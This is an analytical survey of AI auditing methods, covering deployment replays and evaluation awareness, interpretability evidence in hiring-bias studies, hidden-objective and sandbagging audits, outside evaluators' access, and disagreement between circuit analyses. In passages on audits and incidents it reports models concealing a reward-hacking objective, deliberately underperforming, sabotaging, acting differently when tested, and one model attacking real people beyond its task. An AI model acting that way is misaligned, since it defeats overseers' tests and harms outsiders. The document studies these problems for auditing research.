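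The 96% figure does not show that this has happened. A model can consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is, and neither has to change what it does. The figure also comes from a single test, with no matching rate for real work. But the figure is a reason to doubt that a replay is convincing until somebody has checked.

Developers could build better replays from real conversations, and one promising method appears in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had an unreleased OpenAI model write a new one. The model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional tests. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. That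 is accurate enough to spot large changes, but an error of a factor of five could hide the difference between the 5% and 25% in the scheming example.

One prediction was much less accurate. Williams and colleagues expected GPT-5.4 to misuse its search tool as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved unrealistically. Replays may therefore be least reliable for agents, which depend heavily on tools and cause the most concern about scheming.

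### Who supplies the real conditions

These replays also need records of real use, which developers usually hold and cannot share because the conversations are private. An audit that starts from behaviour can therefore still depend on the developer for data, even if it doesn't need the model's weights. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute that anyone can use. It contains a million conversations that users agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. For three recent OpenAI models, predictions based on WildChat were within roughly a factor of three of the real rates on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the rest.

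Organisations that use AI can sometimes supply deployment-like test conditions themselves. The hospital could run last month's scans through the vendor's model without seeing its weights, and AISI's case study drew on its own staff's work with a coding agent. Vishwarupe and colleagues want such organisations, along with independent auditors, to help decide what counts as deployment-like. They warn that if the developer alone decides, auditors could approve whatever the developer already planned to claim.

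Evidence from inside the model could support such an audit. If a developer's tools found that signs of test recognition were as rare in the replays as in real conversations, an auditor would have more reason to trust the measured differential. The auditor would again need the developer's help to check this, but the audit would still be useful without that check.

### Restricting the claim

Sometimes an auditor cannot build test conditions that convincingly imitate real use, either because they lack access or money or because the task exists only as a test, as with a competitive benchmark. In these cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose restricting the claim. The auditor marks the differential as undetermined, treats the claim about real use as weakened and states what evidence would resolve the question. For the training against scheming, the restricted claim is that it reduced covert actions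 under the reported test conditions, which does not by itself establish a lasting reduction in real use.

Bad behaviour in a test deserves attention even when its cause is undetermined. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, using software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as simulated in its reasoning.

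Companies may restrict a claim to avoid a bad result, and buyers may not notice that the new wording promises less. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a public registry that would record each claim, its evidence and any restriction. They also want auditors to keep some methods private and change them over time, since a developer who knows which cues an audit will remove can train a model to behave well when those cues are missing.

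A regulator would still have to decide how an undetermined claim affects a product's release. If the law allowed release anyway, a developer with something to hide would have a reason to withhold records of real use from auditors. Blocking release would give that developer a reason to share them, but small companies with few users might have no records.

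## What a finding inside a model can show about harm to people

The four views differ first on how much a finding inside a model can show about harm. If a probe recovers applicants' ethnicity from a hiring model's activations, researchers know that the activations contain this information, but they don't yet know whether anyone missed an interview because of it.

### The chain from finding to harm

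To connect a finding like this to harm, researchers need separate evidence that the model represents the information, that it uses the information, that it acts on it, that people rely on the result, and that outcomes change.

| Link | Evidence it needs | Can internals evidence supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents something | A probe that works on new examples | Yes |
| The model uses it | An experiment that changes the activations, such as patching | Yes, for the inputs tested |
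| The model acts on it | A measured difference in outputs under realistic conditions | Only in part, because somebody still has to count the outputs |
| People rely on the result | Observations of the people who see the outputs, or experiments with them | No |
| Outcomes change | Records of what happened, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise | No |

Any step between a finding inside a model and a change in people's outcomes can fail. A model may use ethnicity too weakly to change a decision, and recruiters may overrule the decisions that do change. Recruiters' reliance on the model and the resulting outcomes belong to the two outer layers of Weidinger and colleagues' framework. Evidence for every step would show only that outcomes changed, and whether the change counts as harm depends partly on who chose what to measure.

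### An invented hiring model

The numbers in this example are invented. An employer uses a model to recommend applicants for interview, and a probe finds that the model's activations carry applicants' ethnicity. Researchers replace the ethnicity information for one group with that of another, leaving the rest of each application alone, and the share of applicants recommended for interview moves by 4 percentage points. Recruiters follow the model's ranking 80% of the time, whichever group an applicant belongs to, and otherwise treat the groups alike. The gap in interviews is then

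0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 points

or 32 interviews for every 1,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group.

The zero in that sum is an assumption that recruiters favour neither group when they depart from the ranking. A different assumption would change the gap but not the patching result. If recruiters favoured the disadvantaged group by 16 points in those cases, the gap would disappear, because 0.2 × 16 is also 3.2. If they favoured the other group by 10 points, the gap would grow to 5.2.

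### What recruiters do with recommendations

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied this link at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can ignore. The study covered 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

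Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's chance, so a score of 1 means equal chances. If recruiters had contacted the candidates at the top of the system's list, the score would have been 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the list and searched for themselves reached 0.81, and those who looked at the list before searching reached 0.85. The recruiters narrowed the gap even though the search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

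Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how difficult a vacancy seemed, so differences between vacancies may explain some of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The study is good evidence about what recruiters did with the recommendations, but it can't establish whether more women got jobs, because Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired.

Recruiters elsewhere might instead follow a biased model's recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose the candidates favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time, although people without the AI chose equally across groups. Nobody could tell from a model's activations which of these patterns an employer will see.

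### When several employers share a model

Suppose three employers each reject half of their applicants, and some people apply to all three. If the employers decide independently, 12.5% of those people (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) are rejected by all three, but if the employers all adopt one shared model's decisions, 50% are. An auditor who examined the model at only one employer could not tell which was the case.

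Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a milder version of this effect in real records. They studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics, which scores people on how they play a set of online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any. On average, the vendor's models rejected 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, only about 2 in 10,000 would have been rejected from all ten. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied, but there were also more blanket rejections than chance would produce in a more careful calculation that used each position's own rate.

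The same data show how the choice of measure can hide a disparity. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. American regulators may investigate when the ratio of these rates is below 0.8, and here it was 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The vendor had tried to remove bias from every model. The researchers found the disparity in records of the models' recommendations, without studying how the models worked inside.

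*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that repeated rejection need not mean exclusion from work. It points out that employers who share a ranking don't all choose from the same pool, because the first to hire removes its favourites and the next can then take people the first rejected. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too, although different people may be left out. This is a fair objection to reading the 50% in the example as unemployment. It applies less to the screening Bommasani and colleagues studied, where a low score usually means no human considers the application. Sharing a model could also leave the same social group at the bottom of every employer's list.

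### An experiment on hiring bias

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) is the best-known attempt to apply interpretability to this problem. Karvonen and Marks gave language models 111 real CVs from IT workers and asked whether each candidate should get an interview. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, so any difference in interview rates had to come from the names. Every prompt also included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

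In a simple version of the task, four models with openly available weights had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Those gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before answering, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any experiment was 12 points.

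Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found gaps in the same direction in a later test of 14 models. Every model released since 2024 either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. A White applicant who is rejected when a Black applicant with an identical CV is accepted has received unequal treatment, though readers who expected bias against Black applicants may judge these results differently.

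Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias by editing activations. They took a separate set of artificial scenarios and averaged the model's activations for each racial group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction in the activations associated with race. They moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

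*v* is the original activation, *v*′ is the edited one, and *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1. *v* · *u* measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If White-sounding names averaged 3 and Black-sounding names averaged 1, the edit would set every activation's value along the direction to 2. Later steps in the model could then no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups. The researchers did the same for gender, and made the edits at every layer while the model processed the CV.

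The edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also did little damage to scores on a standard test of general knowledge. Two models lost less than half a point, though two versions of Google's Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

Karvonen and Marks measured how the models' recommendations changed, but they didn't study recruiters or applicants, so they couldn't measure how many people would have received an interview as a result. If recruiters already corrected some of the model's bias, as those at Jobindex did, removing 10 points from the model's gap might change the final gap by much less. The prompts also usually lacked a detailed job description, and the study compared only two racial groups and two genders.

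### Whether questions of bias need evidence from inside

Seth and Sankarapu mark internals evidence as "not needed" for limits on bias in their table pairing safety claims with types of evidence. The hiring experiment partly supports them. Karvonen and Marks found the bias by counting interview recommendations, and used the same count to check that the edit had worked. A behavioural test with too little context had missed the bias, and a more realistic behavioural test revealed it.

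But counting outputs didn't explain or repair the bias. In one version of the experiment, the CVs mentioned a college instead of giving names. The models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, perhaps because they inferred race or because of something else about those colleges. The edit for race came from unrelated scenarios that signalled race openly, but it greatly reduced this gap too. This is good evidence, which interview rates alone could not have provided, that the models were inferring race.

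The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender, so a company that relied on them would have found nothing wrong. Instructions not to discriminate had also failed, so the edit to the models' activations was the most reliable repair that Karvonen and Marks tested. They could apply it only to the four open models because it requires control of the activations.

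*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) later examined the opposite case, in which there is a difference inside a model but none in its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller looked for a direction that represents expertise by comparing activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for statements by beginners. Pushing activations along this direction raised the share of candidates that a small Gemma model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. The internal signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

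Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate bias, but their results support a weaker claim, that a difference exists which might affect decisions in some other setting. The push may also have moved the activations much further than a candidate's name does. If so, the natural difference may be too small to change many decisions. The direction is also hard to interpret in Llama 3 8B, one of the three models, because rejected candidates often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones.

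Karvonen and Marks found that models that looked fair in a simple test became biased once the prompt described a real company. This is a reason not to dismiss a difference found inside a model. A sensible response is to run more realistic tests of the model's decisions rather than report the difference as discrimination, because most of the steps between the difference and harm to people have not yet been shown.

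*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions and human preferences were far more sensitive to candidates' demographic identity than models trained only on ordinary text. They favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The extra training had shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring, and their representations of gender and race towards higher odds. The hiring decisions showed that there was a problem, and the internal shifts suggest which stage of training a developer should change.

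### An audit for a hidden objective

The sociotechnical claim that context determines whether a model is safe can also be tested. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, or earning high scores by exploiting flaws in how training is scored, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

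The three teams with full access found the objective and the restricted team did not. The result fits the view that a dangerous tendency can stay hidden if only outputs are examined. It also counts against a strong reading of the claim about context, since the three teams learned something important about a model that had no users and no product built around it.

The experiment's design doesn't establish how much interpretability helped, because the restricted team lacked both the model's weights and its training data. A team might have worked out the objective by reading the training data, without examining any activations. Separating the effects of weights and data would require one team with only the weights and another with only the data, and preferably several of each. Seth and Sankarapu cite the experiment as a success for interpretability tools, yet they describe the losing team as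 the one denied access to data.

The teams also had no harmless model to examine, so the experiment couldn't measure false positives. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which auditors had to distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from models that didn't. In the first phase, they classified only one model in five correctly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports better results in an easier case, where nobody had trained the saboteur models to hide. A person working with an automated agent caught three saboteurs without flagging two harmless models.

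### Comparing the auditors' tools

Human audits are slow, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so later studies used AI agents as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent held hundreds of conversations with each target model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used such agents to compare tools directly. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the target model. The researchers gave the investigator one additional tool at a time and repeated each audit 16 times. None of the tools searched the target's training data, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the 2025 experiment.

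With chat alone, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used another language model to write many varied prompts and then collected the target's responses, without using the target's internals.

Five tools for reading or changing activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had relatively weak training against confession. When the training against confession was stronger, the tools lowered the rate by about 4 points.

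Results varied widely between targets. One target was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools. Another target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internals tools helped the investigator find this, but a tool that made the target write the user's side of a conversation helped, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

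A better investigator might get more from the internals tools, because the agent sometimes failed to follow up the right clue or chased a false lead. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberately planted behaviours may leave clearer traces inside a model than problems that develop during ordinary training.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested similar tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts, mostly because two of the function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

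The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another AI model to predict their results from a record of the original conversation. Three tools that translate activations into words or lists of concepts didn't improve the predictions. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. One tool's output included an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the prompt changes that altered the behaviour.

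This matters for showing that a model uses the information it represents. The study excluded patching and other edits to activations, because a predictor that could make them would be close to running the experiment itself. Its result therefore isn't evidence against the kind of edit that Karvonen and Marks used. But reading activations alone gives only weak evidence about causes. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, advise treating causal claims from tools that only read activations as suggestive, including those in Anthropic's own safety reports.

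### What each side should concede

Even if safety is a property of the whole system, the hidden-objective audit revealed a dangerous tendency before anyone had decided how to use the model. An organisation that studies only its own use of a model may discover such a tendency too late.

People who study model internals should accept that their evidence does not extend to the people who could be harmed. They also need a better argument that only evidence from internals can reveal what a model hides. On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, no tool, behavioural or internals-based, improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The failure of behavioural tests on those models is therefore not evidence that looking inside would have succeeded.

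These experiments support the view that puts behaviour first fairly well, but its supporters should concede that measuring a gap is only the first step in fixing it. An employer that finds an 11-point gap in its model's recommendations has to do something about it, and in the hiring experiment the prompt already included an instruction not to discriminate.

Each side could also describe its findings more precisely. The developer of the invented hiring model could truthfully report that ethnicity shifts the model's recommendations by 4 points on the applications tested. To tell applicants whether the hiring process treats them fairly, the developer would also need the recruiters' records.

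## Whether outsiders can obtain and reproduce internals evidence

If the developer of the hypothetical hiring model reports that ethnicity shifts its recommendations by 4 points, applicants can only take the developer's word for it. To confirm the figure, an outsider would need to access the model's activations, repeat the patching experiment and get a compatible result. Seth and Sankarapu assume in their pilot that outsiders can do this, while Vishwarupe and colleagues would rather not depend on it.

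### The case for deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's outputs. Their co-authors included David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and several researchers from Apollo Research. They presented the paper at FAccT, the accountability tradition's main conference, where work by safety researchers is rare.

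A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so an auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs matter, and those guesses affect the result. A developer who learns which inputs the auditor chose can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also cannot distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, so a refusal might come from either.

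With full access, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input would do most to make the model fail, instead of searching by trial and error. They can also alter the activations directly, which may expose behaviour that is hard to trigger with text, or train the model a little further to see whether a capability that safety training had suppressed comes back.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of interpretability with sycophancy. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. The model's outputs can only provide examples in which it did not. But if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model could not be tailoring its answers to that. The argument is sound, but an auditor can try only some classifiers, and those may miss information that the activations encode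 in another form.

The paper gives similar weight to documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. These help auditors trace a fault to the decision that caused it and choose tests the developer has not run. They may matter more than activations for accountability, because a company's records can show that it knew about a fault and released the model anyway.

Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Auditors could also accept confidentiality duties like those in finance. Employees may be the greater risk, since companies regularly try to recruit their competitors' researchers.

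*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends audits based on outputs, arguing that access to outputs is the minimum for an informative audit, carries fewer risks than deeper access and lets auditors repeat their queries easily. It also says that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a model that acts differently when it recognises a test. The paper is largely compatible with the one by Casper and colleagues, who argue that a thorough audit needs more than this minimum. They add that a weak audit can be worse than none if a good result persuades regulators to look no further.

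### What outside evaluators received in 2026

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without saying what that means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to make the requirement concrete.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outputs and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, a summary of the developer's own results | At least 20 working days |
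| 2 | Also further training, and the probabilities behind each output | Also how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 working days |
| 3 | Also activations and gradients | Also the detailed contents of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 working days |

An auditor needs activations to train a probe, and only the third level of access provides them. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, no outside evaluator had piloted that level on a closed model. They thought developers could already offer the second level, parts of which had precedents. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters worked.

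Outside evaluators often had less time than the code suggests. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is usually enough to find obvious faults but not to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators sometimes received limited information too. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but outsiders cannot check such an assurance.

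By September, the dispute was about whether outsiders would get access to some models at all. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not submit the model to AISI before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get new models from either company. According to 凤凰网, AISI did test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. But developers can withdraw access they give voluntarily, so an audit regime that relied on it would have gaps wherever a developer chose to withhold a model.

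AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 shows what an outsider can do with access to a model. AISI had tested the model without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. To find out why, Järviniemi and colleagues ran simulated repeats, studied the model's actions and written reasoning, and asked it about the limits of its task. They also found similar problems in models from other companies, a comparison that a single developer would find harder to make.

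Developers study their own models' activations. In Anthropic's safety report for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the section on internals includes an analysis of the representations behind destructive actions. In a separate risk report on the same model, Anthropic said it would show redacted passages to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. These reviewers can judge whether the company had a good reason to hide a passage, but reading it does not let them repeat the measurements.

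It is unclear whether any outside evaluator has examined the activations of the newest closed models. An enclave like the one in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot could let evaluators do so. Anyone can study the internals of models with public weights, so researchers can already use those models to test whether two analysts would reach the same result.

### Why two auditors need to agree

Suppose a law requires the employer in the hiring example to file an account of how its model reaches decisions, and a rejected applicant suspects the model of penalising people from one part of town. Two auditors look for the circuit behind the rejections, using the same model and software. To test whether a component matters, the first auditor sets its activations to zero, and the second replaces them with their average over many applications. Researchers use both methods. Only the first auditor's circuit includes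 a path from the applicant's postcode to the decision.

The applicant would cite the first audit and the employer the second, and a regulator would have no obvious reason to prefer either. Suppose there are ten defensible ways to run the analysis, and six of them find the postcode path while four do not. If two auditors each chose a different way, they would disagree in 24 of the 45 possible pairings, or 53%. An employer could also privately run all ten and file one of the four favourable results, and others would still be able to reproduce every step of the filed analysis.

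### How much a circuit depends on the analyst

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Ben left the office, Ben gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". Many interpretability researchers have studied this task, so their methods should be most mature here.

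Mahale varied seven choices:

- the score that the search uses to rank connections in the network (seven options)
- what replaces an activation when the researcher switches a component off (seven)
- how to alter the prompts used for comparison (four)
- how to measure whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour (four)
- how strict the cut-off for including connections is (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
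- the random seed, which selects the prompts (five)

Every option came from a published implementation. Some options are incompatible, so only 18,480 combinations were possible. The library code for one of the seven ranking scores crashed, which reduced the number to 15,840. In more than half of these, no circuit met the cut-off, so 7,561 analyses produced a result.

The circuits had little in common. In the median pair, only 4% of the connections found in either circuit appeared in both. The average overlap was 14%, about 45 times what chance would produce. But chance overlap is tiny in a network with 32,491 connections, so two circuits can far exceed it and still be mostly different.

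Mahale then wrote code that turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of a high-risk system's general logic. Each statement described where in the network most of the circuit lay and how widely it was spread. Two analyses chosen at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, which 41.1% of analyses produced, described a widely spread circuit mostly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, described a compact circuit mostly in the late layers.

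Before running the experiment, Mahale had decided that a disagreement rate above 20% would count as unstable. No control brought the rate below that.

| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs of analyses with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Altered prompts used for comparison | 70.9% |
| Cut-off for including connections | 70.7% |
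| Score used to rank connections | 70.2% |
| What replaces an activation | 70.1% |
| Measure of the circuit's success | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| Size of the circuit, and the statement no longer mentions size | 27.1% |

Circuit size made the biggest difference, but an auditor doesn't choose it directly because it results from the other choices. Discovered circuits disagreed less than random circuits of the same size (27.5% against 42.3%), so the methods do better than random selection.

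To test the objection that different circuits may be the same mechanism in different places, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. The pairs agreed on 60% of examples, but two unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would agree almost as often by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the circuits scored 0.015, so they were not interchangeable.

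Some of the circuits were poor explanations. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51%, about the same as guessing between the two names, to 95%. A third of the analyses produced circuits of the smallest size, 10 connections. A regulator could reasonably reject such circuits, but this might not be enough, since circuits with 2,000 connections still led to different statements in 57% of pairs. The largest circuits, with at least 5,000 connections, always led to the same statement, but this agreement means little because random circuits of that size also all led to a single statement.

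Mahale devised the statements, and a rejected applicant would gain little from hearing "late layers". A version for people affected by a decision focused on which part of the input mattered. Even when the vaguest form of this version allowed only two possible statements, pairs of analyses disagreed 39.5% of the time. The study covers one small model and one task, so its percentages may not apply to a frontier model. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m, which is from a different model family.

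### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Analysts might disagree less if they stated the assumptions behind their methods. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) focuses on "identification assumptions", the conditions that must hold before an experiment supports a causal claim. For instance, a researcher who patches a component and sees the output change may conclude that the model normally uses that component. This conclusion assumes that the patch did not activate a usually inactive route through the network.

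Lin and Liu reviewed ten interpretability papers, chosen to cover several methods, and coded each on four points:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | Two made an explicit causal claim and eight an implicit one, all without giving its basis |
| Does the main text state its identification assumptions? | None had a section on them, six discussed them in part, four did not state them |
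| Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | None did so fully, three checked how sensitive the result was, seven did neither |
| Does it treat a good score as proof of the cause? | Five did, three did so in part, two kept them apart |

Both papers that distinguished a good score from a correct causal explanation mainly criticised existing methods. One, by Makelov and colleagues, found that patching the apparently correct direction in a model's activations changed the model's behaviour as expected, but that activating a different direction at right angles to it had the same effect. A researcher who had tested only the first direction would have got a good score but wrongly explained what caused the behaviour.

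This review covers only ten papers, all coded by one person. Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and report that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found such a section in the main text. The two coders also agreed on how to code the disclosure of assumptions for only 57% of papers. The ten-paper review is therefore the better evidence, but it supports only the claim that some well-known papers leave out important assumptions.

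Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test or stress them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. This would have helped the regulator in the hiring example see why the two audits differed, but not decide which to believe.

### Grades and checklists for circuits

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers develop shared guidelines through an online platform where they can post replications, failed experiments and criticism. Its guidelines for patching have ten steps, from defining the behaviour to repeating some results and trying other measures, prompts and seeds.

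An invented medical case shows what such an audit might catch. Researchers claim to have found the components that a model uses to flag possible heart attacks as urgent. The auditors reproduce the headline results, then notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they compare the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of those components have little effect or shift the scores toward "not urgent". The auditors decide that doctors cannot yet rely on the study. This fits Mahale's finding that the measure of success affected the filed statements more than any other choice on the list.

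The proposal also sketches an automated grade for claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. Software would estimate how much performance falls when each connection is removed, then combine the evidence into a score between 0 and 1. Grades would run from A to E, with cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60. Two auditors with different circuits could both get an A, because the grade assesses each circuit separately.

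A companion checklist asks for evidence that:

- the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour
- its parts are necessary
- it is small
- it works on new data
- interventions confirm its causal role
- it does better than a meaningless baseline
- it stays the same with different random seeds, or when the search has to choose between equally good connections to remove

Lan and colleagues had a language model apply the checklist to a written explanation of a circuit for the name-completion task. The explanation met most of the criteria but gave no evidence of stability across seeds or tied choices. The tool checks only what the explanation contains, so a careful description of a wrong circuit could pass. They present the tool as a practical aid and do not expect anyone to trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it.

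### False confidence from a partial search

Two auditors who agree might both have missed the same thing. Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, although the circuit is in the other 70%.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a search can establish. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a deception circuit, that the circuit could equally well be anywhere, and that the search would certainly recognise it. After finding nothing, the chance is

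(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

A real search might establish less, because methods can fail even on the parts they cover. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without computing them the way the model does. A circuit can be enough to reproduce the model's behavior on the test examples but miss unusual cases. A dictionary entry can have a convincing label but no effect on what the model does, and an entry with a harmless label can contribute to deception. Removing a circuit doesn't guarantee that the behavior is gone, because the model may develop a backup.

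Barez and colleagues recommend that every report state how much of the model the analysis covered and word its conclusion to match. For example, a team might report that it found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections estimated to be most important, and another team could check that claim. But a claim to have analyzed "30% of the computations" assumes a way to measure coverage that their survey treats as hypothetical.

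Careful work can still reach the wrong answer. Two studies gave competing accounts of the algorithm that networks learned when trained on a kind of abstract arithmetic, and a third found both accounts incomplete. The survey and the auditability proposal both use this example, but they share three authors, including Barez, so they are not independent sources for it.

### Replies to the evidence of disagreement

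A simple probe may be more stable than the circuits Mahale tested, but the evidence is mixed. A trained linear probe is a fixed list of numbers, so a verifier who applies it to the same activations will get the same score. But two auditors who train their own probes may choose different examples, and von Klinski and colleagues found that the choice of examples can determine whether a probe detects lying or disobedience. Sparse autoencoders are less likely to be stable, since Lan and colleagues cite research in which training with different random seeds produced different dictionary entries.

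The reply that behavioural tests also depend on the analyst has better evidence. Charnock and colleagues warn that test results are sensitive to how evaluators try to draw out a capability. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, for example, the racial gaps they measured depended on how realistic the prompts were. But each figure was correct for its own prompts, and anyone who could query the model could repeat the test with different prompts. Two circuits proposed to explain the same behaviour on the same prompts are harder to reconcile, and outsiders often cannot run a third analysis.

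Better standards might also reduce the disagreement. Lan and colleagues point to biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information to report for gene-activity experiments. Mahale's results suggest that fixing any one choice would not be enough. Fixing all of them would make auditors agree because they would all run the same analysis, but the result could still be wrong.

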